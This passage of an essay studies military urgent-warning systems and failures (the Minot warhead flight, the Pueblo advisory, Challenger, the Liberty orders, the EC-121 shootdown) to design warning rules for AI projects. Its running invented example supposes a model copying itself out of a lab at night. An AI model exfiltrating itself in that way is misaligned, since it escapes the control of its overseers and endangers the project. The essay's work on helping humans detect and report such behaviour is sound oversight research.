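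In the 2018 manual, the 20 minutes started when the unit received the tasking. Its sample report shows a tasking message timed at 14:45, received at 14:48 and answered at 14:58. The reply lists the unit, its location, the command that sent the tasking and the two earlier times, and has a line for delays. The 2026 instruction counts the 20 minutes "from incident", but the only incident in this kind of drill is the tasking itself, so the new wording may change little in practice.

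A WHITE PINNACLE drill is a good test of whether the chat room works, the phone number is right and the person on duty knows the format. But because it starts with an order to report, it doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed a real danger, recognized it or decided to report it. Those three stages took the engineer at 3 a.m. 55 minutes, and the drill would have skipped them all. The drill also allows more time than a real report does. A unit that answers in 18 minutes passes, but would have missed the 15-minute deadline for a PINNACLE and the five-minute deadline for a NUCFLASH.

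The U.S. Marine Corps counts the exercise as a success if the report gets through in time by at least one of several methods. This is a fair measure of whether a warning would arrive, but a dead phone line could go unnoticed for months if the chat room kept working. Exercise records should therefore include the result for each method as well as the overall one.

Neither the services nor the Joint Staff seems to publish WHITE PINNACLE results, so the public doesn't know how often units pass. There also appears to be no public inspection report or audit showing how many OPREP-3 reports meet their deadlines. The Air Force maintains self-assessment checklists for its reporting program, so some of the data probably exists inside the government. The five- and 15-minute figures show what commanders want from their units, but without that data it is unclear whether units achieve them.

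Training requirements have become lighter. In 2018 command posts had to train new commanders and first sergeants within 30 days of their assignment and then twice a year. Command posts now have 60 days and then repeat the training annually, and a documented email is enough. A new commander could therefore be responsible for approving urgent reports for almost two months before learning which events require one.

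### When the clock starts

Air Force deadlines run from the incident. The U.S. Marine Corps gives its units 15 minutes from "becoming aware" of an event to make a PINNACLE report, and 30 minutes from either the event or awareness of it for lower-level reports. The Marine Corps page for the order, *MCO 3504.2A* (2013), still marks it as current. Counting from the incident and counting from awareness give the same deadline if a unit sees the incident as it happens, but the deadlines can differ by a day or more if nobody notices it at first.

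In August 2007, an aircraft mistakenly carried nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. According to U.S. Air Force briefing slides, the munitions left the storage area at Minot at 9:25 a.m. on August 29. Staff at Barksdale identified the unauthorized transfer between 8:37 and 8:50 p.m. the next day, more than 35 hours later. Officers there immediately notified the National Military Command Center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How warheads made an unplanned flight*. The article calls the event a "Bent Spear", a flagword for nuclear weapons incidents that fall short of an accident.

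The 2018 manual, written long after the event, requires a BENT SPEAR report within 15 minutes of the incident. If the incident began when the munitions left storage, the report would have been due at 9:40 a.m. on August 29, while crews were still moving them to the aircraft. Nobody could have met that deadline, because nobody yet knew about the incident. Under the Marines' deadline, the officers at Barksdale may well have been on time, though neither account gives the exact time of their call.

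One weakness of the awareness clock is that people can disagree about when awareness began. In the Los Angeles Times version, an airman noticed something unusual about the missiles after a transport crew arrived at 8:45 p.m., and a supervisor examined them and ordered them secured within an hour. A 15-minute deadline would have expired soon after 9:00 if the airman's suspicion started the clock, but perhaps as late as 10:00 or 10:15 if the supervisor's confirmation did. The Marine order doesn't settle whose awareness counts, which gives a late unit an incentive to choose the later moment.

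The Air Force's rules mix the two approaches. Under the 2018 manual, an initial report carried the time of the event, even if the event became reportable only later. But in both versions, when a unit upgrades a report because of new information, the report can carry the time the unit received that information. In the drone example, the PINNACLE report would be marked 3:20, when the radar station called, although the drone had crossed the border at 3:12. The 15 minutes would presumably end at 3:35. But the 2026 table still counts them from the incident, which would make the deadline 3:27 and the wing's 3:29 report two minutes late.

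An incident clock suits missile launches and explosions, which sensors and bystanders usually detect at once. Many AI dangers would be harder to notice. In the engineer's case, the sign appeared at 3:00, but the engineer didn't recognize the danger until 3:35. A 15-minute incident clock would have run out at 3:15, or earlier if the model had started copying itself before anything showed in the log. A 15-minute awareness clock would have started at 3:35 and run out at 3:50, while the engineer was still deciding whether to send a warning. The engineer would have missed both deadlines, but could have met the second by deciding faster.

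An AI project would probably do better to count the deadline from when staff become aware of a danger, and to record the time of the incident as well. Staff can then meet the deadline, and the gap between the two times shows how long the danger went unnoticed, which was the more serious failure at Minot and Barksdale. Awareness should begin when anyone on the shift first suspects a danger, because counting from a supervisor's confirmation would leave out the time spent finding the supervisor. An AI project also has an advantage over a missile crew because its systems can log when an alert appeared on a screen and when someone opened it, which makes it harder to change the starting time afterward.

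## Deciding to send: thresholds, authority and softened warnings

In the invented example, the engineer recognizes the danger at 3:35 and takes 20 minutes to decide to send a warning. In that time, one person has to judge, usually on weak evidence, whether the danger is serious enough to wake people up.

### How sure the sender needs to be

Call the probability that the danger is real p, the loss if nobody warns of a real danger M, and the cost of a false alarm F. Staying silent costs p × M on average. If a timely warning prevents the loss, sending one costs (1 − p) × F on average. Sending is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

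p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that the theft of the model's weights would cost $1 billion and a false alarm $1 million, mostly for pausing the training run. The threshold for sending a warning is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. An engineer who sees a 1 percent chance that the model is copying itself should send the warning, because silence would cost $10 million on average and the warning just under $1 million.

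Rough figures are good enough here. If a false alarm cost ten times as much, the threshold would still be only 1 percent. If the response stopped the theft only half the time, the warning would save half as much and the threshold would be 0.2 percent. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not would be justified only if a false alarm cost as much as the theft.

An engineer won't do this arithmetic at 3 a.m., but the people who write the engineer's instructions can use it to say in advance that a small chance of danger is enough to justify sending a warning. They should also say that most warnings will turn out to be false, since odd log entries are common and escaping models are presumably rare.

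### What the sender stands to lose

The engineer doesn't pay the $1 million or the $1 billion. A false alarm brings the engineer some embarrassment and perhaps a worse performance review. Staying silent about a real danger could be much worse for the engineer, but only if somebody later finds out that the engineer saw the sign.

In an invented example, the engineer would pay $20,000 to avoid the consequences of a false alarm and $80,000 to avoid the blame for a missed danger, but thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of being found out. The expected cost of staying silent about a real danger is then $20,000. The same formula gives the probability of danger above which a purely self-interested engineer would send the warning.

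| Situation | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost of silence about a real danger | Send above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, no special rules | $20,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| Engineer, with protection for honest mistakes | $1,000 | $20,000 | 4.8% |
| Engineer, with protection and a log of who opened the alert | $1,000 | $80,000 | 1.2% |
| The project as a whole | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |

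Most engineers also care about the project and the public, so their real thresholds would be lower. But at a 10 percent chance of theft, a self-interested engineer without protection stays silent, which costs the project $100 million on average. Protecting honest mistakes closes most of the gap. The log closes some of the rest, but it could backfire, because an engineer who expects to be blamed for having seen an alert has a reason not to open it.

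Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that such personal consequences keep people quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. The sample is small and the interviews covered everyday problems, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people stay silent in an emergency.

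People also hold back bad news that isn't their fault. Rosen and Tesser (1970), in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information*, ran an experiment in which students had to tell another participant about a message from home. Students who knew the news was good were more likely to say so than students who knew it was bad. An engineer reporting a colleague's model has more at stake than these students did.

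### The advisory before the *Pueblo* sailed

In December 1967 the US Navy was preparing to send the spy ship *Pueblo* along the coast of North Korea. It would sail "alone and virtually unarmed", in the words of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The route was in international waters, and the operating commands rated the risk minimal.

NSA analysts had worried about this coast early in 1967, when they sent a message to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and many Navy commands advising that North Korea might act against the *Pueblo*'s sister ship, the *Banner*. The Navy went ahead with the mission. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, an article in the CIA's journal (Mobley, 2015), says that North Korea did not react. *The TRS Program Part II*, NSA's history of its ship-based collection, says that the *Banner* was harassed but could carry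 on.

Either way, the ship returned safely. This could make the advisory look like a false alarm, but it was weak evidence about the next voyage. If such a voyage had a one-in-ten chance of provoking an attack, nine out of ten would still have ended without one. The analysts were frustrated because nobody seemed to have read their message, so they had less reason to expect another one to achieve anything.

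NSA wrote another warning anyway. Eugene Sheck, who ran NSA's mobile collection office and had helped plan the *Pueblo*'s mission, later recalled that a junior analyst had drafted a strident warning and recommended canceling the patrol. The Navy controlled the mission and NSA's managers didn't want to interfere, so the message became weaker as it went up NSA's review chain.

The version that NSA sent on December 29 was a "background" message. It said that North Korea was extremely sensitive to reconnaissance flights near its borders and reacted to South Korean fishing boats. But it also said that there was no evidence of North Korean vessels harassing anyone more than 12 miles from the coast, which would have reassured a reader who knew that the *Pueblo* would stay in international waters. It did not use the word "warning." A sentence near the end said of the Pacific Fleet's plan, "The above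 is not intended to reflect adversely on CINCPACFLT deployment proposal." According to NSA's own history, somebody added this sentence to make the message less obtrusive.

The reviewers also cut the address list. NSA's *Draft of Pueblo Papers* (1992), a memorandum by someone who had worked on the message, says that the analysts first addressed it to everyone who had received the *Banner* advisory. During coordination, the reviewers thought it more prudent to send it only to the Joint Reconnaissance Center, the office under the Joint Chiefs that reviewed such missions. The second advisory was therefore no longer addressed to the Navy commands that had ignored the first.

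On the same date, NSA replied to a request from the Pacific Fleet with a different message, listing the signals it wanted the *Pueblo* to collect. NSA's *Questions and Answers*, prepared for its director after the ship was lost, describes this message and says NSA supported the mission because it could not get the intelligence any other way. Because NSA wanted that intelligence, it was a poor judge of how strongly to warn about the ship.

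According to the prepared answers, NSA took no further action at the reconnaissance center after sending its "message warning of North Korean sensitivity". NSA's Pacific headquarters received a copy on January 2, for information only, and did not act on it. The answers say that acting on it there would have been improper because it would have bypassed the Joint Chiefs, who were responsible for assessing the risk along with the military commands. The word "warning" comes from the question, which was written later. NSA had avoided the word when it could still have made a difference.

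North Korea seized the *Pueblo* on January 23, 1968, 25 days after the advisory. It held the crew until December and took a large quantity of secret documents and encryption equipment. The advisory had arrived in plenty of time, but late in Washington's review of the mission and during the holidays.

It is unclear whether the original draft would have stopped the voyage. Mobley thinks that the same information, packaged differently, would probably have stopped the mission or at least forced the military to reconsider the risk. The 1992 memorandum expresses more doubt that wider distribution would have changed anything, given how the Navy had treated the *Banner* advisory. The *Banner* case is the closest thing to a test, and the Navy sailed. But a recommendation to cancel would have been harder to overlook than a background note, because somebody would have had to reject it.

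Later NSA summaries can leave a different impression. *The TRS Program Part II* says that NSA warned, though tentatively, that the mission was "probably not wise". NSA's *USS Pueblo Release Summary* says that the agency "signed off" on the mission and that it forwarded a warning statement. An AI project that wants to learn from its own near misses should keep every draft of a warning, because the final text doesn't show what the analyst believed, and people may remember the warning as firmer than it was once they know the outcome.

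### The night before *Challenger*

NSA's reviewers weakened a warning before it left the agency. With the space shuttle *Challenger*, the engineers' warning reached NASA unsoftened, but their own managers then withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. All seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the events of the night before the launch.

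Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, learned on the afternoon of January 27 that the launch site would be unusually cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints would harden and close the gap too slowly. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

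George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, challenged the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Then the senior manager in the room, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

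The threshold in the formula had moved. A contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." NASA staff had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he couldn't. Even perfect foresight would not have supplied the proof Lund thought they needed. As Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out at the hearing, five of the six joints held. One failure among six would not prove that a given seal would fail, but a far smaller risk would have justified waiting for warmer weather.

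Participants disagreed about how much the pressure mattered. Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before. Mason said they made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier launches. If Hardy is right, NASA may have talked contractors out of other concerns without losing a shuttle, and nobody investigated those discussions.

At the end of the call, Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had not changed his mind, but he believed that managers had the right to decide after hearing the engineers, and that he had done all he could. The silence sounded like agreement to people on the call who didn't know this.

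The people with authority over the launch never heard about the dispute. Reinartz had decided not to raise it with Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, although his own deputy had suggested doing so. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he didn't mention the O-rings. NASA's launch criteria included a limit for weather in the recovery area, and exceeding it required a discussion. That limit was a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that obliges someone to send a warning. The criteria had no trigger for the temperature of the joints, on which the crew's lives depended, so Mulloy regarded that matter as resolved at his own level.

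At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the discussion had resolved it. Lucas testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many engineers opposed it. The commission concluded that a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Some of this is hindsight, since everybody testified after the accident, but one sentence would have been enough to tell Lucas that the contractor's engineers still objected.

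A safety office might have sent that sentence if it had been on the call, but the Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite one. In earlier years, too, NASA had minimized the growing trouble with the joints in briefings and reports to management, according to the Commission's chapter on the history of the design.

### Who may send, and who may edit

A project can let anyone send a warning, tell people to send one when in doubt, remove the approval chain, and protect people who make honest mistakes. These remedies address different causes, and the two cases suggest that none is enough alone.

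Open authority to send warnings would have let the NSA analyst release the first draft. It might not have helped Boisjoly, who thought the decision belonged to his managers. An engineer in that position needs to be instructed to report a continuing disagreement, because he might not act on permission alone. The authority must also cover contractors, since Boisjoly worked for one.

The CRITIC directive's rule to send when in doubt would have helped more at Thiokol than at NSA. The Thiokol engineers had evidence but no proof, and the rule would have put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to launch. The NSA reviewers seem to have worried more about whose business the mission was than about whether the facts were right.

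The most direct remedy in the case of the NSA message was to take away the reviewers' power to edit. The CRITIC directive is weaker on this point than it looks, because the text that ODNI has published doesn't forbid agencies to review or rewrite a message before sending it. It also makes agency heads responsible for timely reporting, which could encourage them to add a check. NSA's separate handbook may settle whether such reviews are allowed. An AI project should settle this in the rule itself, with a ban on prior approval like the one the Air Force had in 2018.

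Managers sometimes know things that the sender doesn't, so banning all comment from them would lose information. A better rule would let them add a signed note but not change or hold the original warning. The Joint Reconnaissance Center would then have received the analyst's recommendation to cancel, followed by a manager's remark that the decision was the Navy's. Lucas would have received Boisjoly's objection along with Thiokol's reasons for overruling it. The readers might still have made the same choices, but they would have known there was a decision to make.

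Protection for good-faith errors is the easiest of the four changes to make, and in the invented figures it lowers the engineer's threshold the most. It solves only part of the problem, because it protects individuals and not their agencies. According to NSA's history, the agency could not have done more without risking an accusation of meddling in Navy affairs. A rule about performance reviews would not have removed that fear. The receiving organization would have had to say beforehand that it wanted warnings about its own plans.

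The usual objection to letting anyone send a warning is that it would produce too many false alarms. The threshold would be set by the most nervous person, rather than by the most reluctant of several people who must approve a warning. If 400 people may send warnings and each sends a mistaken one every five years, there will be 80 false alarms a year, costing $80 million at $1 million each.

That estimate assumes that the project pauses the training run every time. If a duty officer can dismiss nine out of ten false alarms after a short check costing $10,000, the yearly cost falls to about $9 million, and preventing a single $1 billion theft would cover that cost for more than a century. CRITIC's designers relied on a similar check at headquarters. But the check has to be quick, because someone may be stealing the weights while the officer investigates.

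Part of the objection still holds, because after dozens of false alarms officers may take longer over the next warning or stop believing a particular sender. The $9 million doesn't include this harm. A project with this problem should first try training senders better and putting more officers on duty. Letting fewer people send warnings would immediately make the figures look better, because there would be fewer false alarms on record and usually no trace of the warnings that nobody sent.

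## Delays in transmission and handling: Liberty, Pueblo and the EC-121

Even after someone decides to send an urgent message, it can arrive too late. This happened to the US military in three well-documented cases between 1967 and 1969, involving the intelligence ships Liberty and Pueblo and an EC-121 reconnaissance plane. Slow and badly run message centers caused part of the delay in each case. Much of the rest came from people who held a message, left someone off the address list or waited for permission to act.

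### Five messages to the *Liberty*

When war broke out between Israel and Egypt on June 5, 1967, the commander of the US Sixth Fleet ordered his ships and aircraft to stay at least 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war. The USS *Liberty*, which collected signals intelligence, was not yet part of the fleet, so the order didn't cover it. The ship came under the fleet's control on June 7, but nobody extended the order to it. Its instructions still allowed it to come within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt and 6.5 of Israel.

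That afternoon the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided to move the ship farther out. They and the US commands in Europe released five messages over the next 11 hours. Although these were orders going down the chain of command, they depended on the same kinds of message centers, relay stations and duty officers as a warning going up it.

The Greenwich times below and the precedence of the two messages from the Joint Chiefs come from the 1971 congressional report that NSA reprinted. The precedence of the Sixth Fleet's comes from *Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981).

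| Message | Precedence | Released | Main delays | Fate of the ship's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs to European Command: stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | Priority | 22:41, June 7 | More than 14 hours at the Pentagon's Army station, then sent to the Philippines | Broadcast to the fleet at 21:35, June 8 |
| Joint Chiefs to European Command: stay 100 miles away | Immediate | About 01:10, June 8 | 2 hours 25 minutes at the same station, then sent to the Philippines | Filed at NSA in Maryland |
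| Naval Forces Europe to Sixth Fleet: carry out the 100-mile order | Not stated | 04:55 | Reached the fleet in 23 minutes | None; nobody informed the ship |
| European Command to Naval Forces Europe: carry out the 100-mile order | Not stated | 06:25 | 46 minutes in the message center, then about 9 hours in relays | Broadcast at 16:46 |
| Sixth Fleet to *Liberty*: move away | Immediate | 09:17 | Over an hour and a quarter on the flagship, then sent to Greece | Broadcast at 15:25 |

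None of the five messages had reached the *Liberty* when Israeli aircraft attacked it at 12:10 on June 8. Torpedo boats followed 25 minutes later. The attacks killed 34 of the crew and wounded 75.

### What held the messages up

The Joint Chiefs gave their first message only priority precedence, which helps explain why it waited so long at the Pentagon. But it waited 14 hours, and even the later allied manual allows no more than six for a priority message. The second message had immediate precedence and still sat for more than two hours before the station sent the ship's copy. Defense officials said other messages of equal or higher precedence were ahead of it, but they had no records to support this.

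Routing errors did more damage. A clerk at the Pentagon put the wrong routing code on the 100-mile order, which sent the Mediterranean copies to the Philippines. Staff there caught the mistake and re-sent the copies within an hour. The corrected route ran through the Pentagon, where clerks misread the code and sent the order to NSA. The Sixth Fleet's own message reached an Army relay station at Asmara, in what is now Eritrea, by 12:00. The Navy station that would broadcast it to the ship was within a mile, but the Army station sent it to Greece.

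European Command had guarded against some of this by sending its message over two routes. A relay station in Pirmasens, West Germany, lost one copy. The station was short of qualified staff and overloaded with traffic from units leaving France. The other copy reached the naval headquarters and the Sixth Fleet by 07:35, but the duplicate did not help the *Liberty*, whose copy still had to pass through several more relays.

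A telephoned order should have been faster than any of these messages. At 23:50 on June 7, more than 12 hours before the attack, an officer acting for the Joint Chiefs called the duty officer at Naval Forces Europe and ordered that the ship stay 100 miles out. The headquarters drafted an order to the Sixth Fleet but waited for the written version, which arrived at 03:12, and acted only after European Command telephoned at 03:25 and told it to.

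The duty officer may have had reason to hesitate, because the Joint Chiefs had skipped a level of command by calling the naval headquarters directly and had sent it their written order only for information. Gerhard and Millington report that the Joint Chiefs' own fact-finding team considered this procedure irregular. A telephone order is faster than a written one only if the person who answers already knows that the caller has the authority to give it.

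The Sixth Fleet acknowledged the order at 04:45 but took another four and a half hours to release its message to the ship. The fleet's commander could have used a voice circuit but chose ordinary message traffic.

The Sixth Fleet's order was broadcast 15 hours and 35 minutes after the telephone call. Naval Forces Europe took 4 hours and 55 minutes of this, the Sixth Fleet's staff took 4 hours and 32 minutes, and transmission took 6 hours and 8 minutes. About 60 percent of the time passed before the order entered the message system.

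Correcting the last routing error would not have gotten the order to the ship in time. The Navy station at Asmara took 15 minutes to broadcast the order after receiving it. If the Army station had handed it over at 12:00, the broadcast would have gone out at about 12:15, when the ship was already under attack.

If the ship was 12.5 miles from the coast and could sail straight out at 15 knots, it would also have needed almost six hours to reach 100 miles, so the order had to arrive by about 06:20. The telephone call came six and a half hours before that deadline, and the Sixth Fleet acknowledged the order an hour and a half before it. Even if the ship had received the order instantly at 09:17, it could have sailed only about 43 miles before the attack. That might have been enough to avoid the attack, but nobody in Washington had planned on such a narrow margin.

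The *Liberty*'s best chance was probably the copy of the 100-mile order addressed to it for information. Navy officers who had commanded ships told investigators for the House Appropriations Committee that the captain would have moved the ship within minutes of receiving such a copy, without waiting for his immediate superior. But the Pentagon station sent the ship's copy more than an hour and a half after European Command's. An AI project could avoid this delay by sending any order to stop a training run to the control room and the managers at the same time, and by telling the control room beforehand not to wait for the managers.

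### Precedence inflation

The Sixth Fleet's order waited on the flagship because one flash and seven immediate messages were already being prepared. The House investigators drew on Defense Department data about 452 flash and immediate messages related to the crisis. According to Gerhard and Millington, only 22 percent of the flash messages and 30 percent of the immediate ones met the official criteria for those labels. Officers had used immediate precedence to reassign enlisted men, set up press conferences and reorganize Army Reserve units.

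If the same percentages held on the flagship, only about two of the eight messages ahead of the *Liberty*'s order belonged there. Eight messages are too few to be sure, but without the rest ahead of it, the order might have left the flagship most of an hour earlier.

A standard result from queueing theory shows how much harm this does. Suppose a circuit sends one message at a time, takes an average of one minute to send each, and is busy 90 percent of the time. Messages arrive at random, and their sending times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution with the same average at every precedence. The operator always sends the waiting message with the highest precedence next, but doesn't interrupt one already going out.

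A new message of the top class has to wait for two things. It waits for the message in service to finish, which takes W0 on average, and for any top-class messages already in line. If top-class messages use a share ρ1 of the circuit's capacity and wait W1 on average, sending those already in line takes ρ1 × W1. So:

W1 = W0 + ρ1 × W1

W1 = W0 / (1 − ρ1)

With exponential sending times, a message in progress always has an average of one minute left. The circuit is busy 90 percent of the time, so the average wait for the message in progress to finish, W0, is 0.9 minutes. At this load, a message below the top class waits ten times as long as a top-class message.

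| Capacity used by the top class | Average wait, top class | Average wait, everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 60% | 2.25 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 90% (every message) | 9 minutes | – |

The average wait across all messages is nine minutes in every row. Precedence labels can't reduce that average, and a sender who claims a higher label gains time by making other senders wait longer. The gain grows as the abuse spreads. Moving a message up to the top class saves about eight and a half minutes when that class takes 5 percent of capacity, and more than 20 minutes when it takes 60 percent. Once everybody else writes "immediate", an officer who wants a press conference arranged today has a good reason to write it too, and warnings against overuse don't remove that reason.

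The rules for flash let operators interrupt lower-class messages, but this helps only while few messages are flash. In the same model, the wait for a flash message falls to about three seconds when 5 percent of messages are flash, and to about a minute and a half when 60 percent are. If every message is flash, operators have nothing to interrupt and the wait is nine minutes again.

The separate CRITIC network had few problems during the 1967 crisis. NSA helped keep it clear on June 8 by telling its stations to send fewer routine reports electronically.

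An AI project's network would probably have plenty of spare capacity, but the formula also applies to a duty officer who reads one alert at a time. If the officer is busy 90 percent of the time and every site marks every alert as urgent, a real emergency waits nine minutes on average before the officer reads it. If the officer could handle each alert in half a minute, they would be busy only 45 percent of the time, and the average wait would fall to about 25 seconds even with every alert still marked urgent. Shortening alerts would therefore help more than adding another precedence level.

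### The *Pueblo*'s CRITIC messages

On January 23, 1968, North Korea seized the spy ship *Pueblo*. NSA's softened advisory had not kept the ship away. A patrol boat ordered it to stop at about noon local time, or 10 p.m. the previous evening in Washington. During and just after the seizure, naval commands put five messages into the CRITIC system, which any command or official could do by marking a message "X CRITIC".

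These details come from *Memorandum for the Record on the Secret Pueblo Hearings*, in which NSA's general counsel, Banner, summarized what the agency's director, General Marshall Carter, told a House subcommittee in January 1969. Carter had read the first CRITIC, about the order to stop, at roughly 11:40 p.m. Washington time, one hour and 39 minutes after the event it reported. Within minutes, the Pueblo radioed that North Koreans were coming aboard. Its last message arrived at 12:32 a.m.

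The figure of one hour and 39 minutes covers more than transmission. It includes the time the ship took to write the message, the time a shore station took to relay it as a CRITIC, and any wait between its arrival at NSA and Carter's reading it. Still, Carter testified that the system was outdated and that NSA was relying on makeshift arrangements until it could install automatic switches.

The *Pueblo*'s routine reports were far slower. Fishing trawlers came close to the ship at about 10:25 p.m. Washington time on January 21, and Mobley thinks they probably alerted the North Korean military. According to a CIA chronology, the ship's situation reports on this and other contacts reached the Pentagon no earlier than 5:50 a.m. on January 23, more than 31 hours after the trawlers' approach and five hours after the ship went off the air. Some of that time may have passed before the ship sent the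 reports, but a commander in Washington would have learned of the trawlers only after losing the ship.

American listening stations also picked up the North Koreans' communications. In NSA's *Response to Queries Regarding the EC-121 and USS Pueblo Incidents* (1970), an analyst office said it took about three hours to issue a report on one relevant intercept. The report came out about half an hour after the ship's final message. The *Pueblo* had its own linguists, but their Korean was rusty. Mobley cites an NSA assessment that qualified linguists would have understood 20 minutes before the first shots that the patrol boats were maneuvering to fire. No improvement to the CRITIC network could have recovered those 20 minutes, because the delay came from the linguists' weak Korean.

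A House subcommittee under Otis Pike investigated the seizure of the Pueblo. According to *Time*, it charged in 1969 that inefficient command and communications sometimes left US forces powerless in sudden emergencies. In a July 1969 memorandum, *Report of the House Special Subcommittee on the USS Pueblo*, NSA complained that the chronologies on four pages of the subcommittee's report "misrepresent CRITIC message handling times."

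The memorandum doesn't give the correct times. According to the memorandum, the Defense Department's formal reply was not expected to address factual errors in the report, so NSA would have to negotiate a correction with the subcommittee's lawyer. The copy of the report that NSA has published is dated July 28, almost three weeks after the meeting described in the memorandum, so there was at least time for a correction. If NSA was right, the CRITIC network deserves less of the blame, but the broader criticism would stand because it also concerned what commanders did with the messages they received.

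### The loss of the EC-121

In April 1969, a North Korean fighter shot down a US Navy EC-121, a slow, propeller-driven reconnaissance plane, over the Sea of Japan about 80 miles from the coast. All 31 men aboard died. The times below come from NSA's *The National Security Agency and the EC-121 Shootdown* (1989).

| Washington time, April 14–15 | Minutes from shootdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:35 p.m. | −12 | An Air Force listening station detects the fighters |
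| 11:40 | −7 | The station has begun sending warnings to the plane |
| 11:45 | −2 | The station reports the fighters to 43 addressees |
| 11:47 | 0 | Probable shootdown |
| 12:04 a.m. | +17 | Two US fighters take off from South Korea |
| 12:44 | +57 | The station issues a CRITIC |
| 12:50 | +63 | The White House Situation Room receives it |
| About 1:00 | About +73 | The plane's squadron learns of the probable shootdown |
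| About 4:00 | About +250 | Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, telephones President Nixon |

The station sent three warnings, and nobody knows whether the crew received any of them. Air Force reconnaissance planes had equipment that automatically acknowledged a warning by switching on a light at a console on the ground. The Navy hadn't installed it on the EC-121. The NSA official in charge of mobile collection thought cost was one reason, and that the Navy didn't appreciate the need for it.

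On the day of the shootdown, Pacific Command reported that the crew had acknowledged the warnings. The report reached Nixon, and the White House believed it for a while. NSA later traced the acknowledgments to a radio operator in Japan, who had confirmed receiving the warnings before broadcasting them to the plane. An acknowledgment needs to identify who gave it, or a relay station's receipt can be mistaken for the recipient's. The Air Force's current five-minute rule for watch cells avoids this confusion because it names the offices that must answer.

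The report went to 43 addressees, but not to the squadron that flew the plane or the Navy station in Japan that was following the flight. A follow-up at 12:20 a.m. went to the same list. The Navy station tried ten times to reach the plane by radio between midnight and 1:12 a.m. At first its staff weren't especially worried, because contact with these flights was often poor. A duty officer at the squadron had picked up the warning broadcasts and spent half an hour telephoning for news.

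Both units learned of the probable shootdown from a copy of the CRITIC that went to a different list. Within ten minutes, the squadron asked for a search, and a rescue plane was in the air by 1:44 a.m. An earlier search might not have found survivors, since a missile had caused major structural damage to the plane. The omission still shows a weakness of fixed distribution lists, because every message will leave out the same recipients until somebody corrects the list.

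The 57 minutes before the CRITIC caused the most argument. The Washington Post called the delay "intolerable" and pointed out that a missile attack might give the country only 30 minutes' warning. NSA replied that the station had judged a shootdown probable at 12:42 and issued the CRITIC two minutes later, and that Washington had acknowledged the message within seven minutes of its release. The station met CRITIC's ten-minute standard, which ran from recognition.

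The two sides measured the delay differently. The station spent 55 of the 57 minutes establishing what had happened. It replotted the tracks, asked other stations what they had, and considered whether the pilot had dived below radar coverage to escape. That was a reasonable possibility, and the plane wasn't due to land until 1:30 a.m. But the station had lost track of the plane by 11:51 p.m., after seeing a fighter's track merge with it. Under the present directive's instruction to send a CRITIC even when in doubt, the station could have issued one then and corrected it if the plane turned up. Instead, it issued the CRITIC after an officer at NSA headquarters advised it to do so immediately.

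When commanders in Japan complained that the CRITIC was late, NSA replied that a CRITIC was for informing Washington, and that the commanders had already received the same facts faster by voice and teletype. This was true of the Air Force commander who launched the two fighters, but not of the Navy squadron.

The message took six minutes to get from the listening station to the White House, but Nixon didn't hear about it until more than three hours later. NSA's history doesn't give the time Kissinger learned of it. Kissinger called Nixon at about 4 a.m. and told him that officials were still putting the facts together. He called again at 7 to arrange a meeting.

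The Joint Chiefs asked NSA for convincing evidence that a president could be reached quickly in an emergency. NSA responded with CRITIC handling times, which measure delivery to offices such as the Situation Room. These times are good evidence that the White House could get a message quickly, but they don't measure how long its staff would take to wake the President. Waiting to wake Nixon may have been sensible, because the EC-121 was already lost and the search didn't need his approval. But a three-hour wait could be disastrous if an AI model were still copying itself. A project's watch center therefore needs a written rule about which warnings justify waking the decision-maker.

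### Inquiries and repairs

The Joint Chiefs' team on the *Liberty* finished its work on June 20, 1967, 12 days after the attack, and made 17 recommendations, according to Gerhard and Millington. Nine concerned responsibilities and control of operations, and the other eight covered communications, including the handling of traffic and the supply of trained staff. NSA helped to follow up three of the recommendations, including a proposal to rely more on dedicated command circuits than on circuits shared with other users. Messages on a dedicated circuit don't have to wait behind messages about press conferences and reassignments. In January 1968, the *Pueblo*'s routine reports still took hours to reach the Pentagon.

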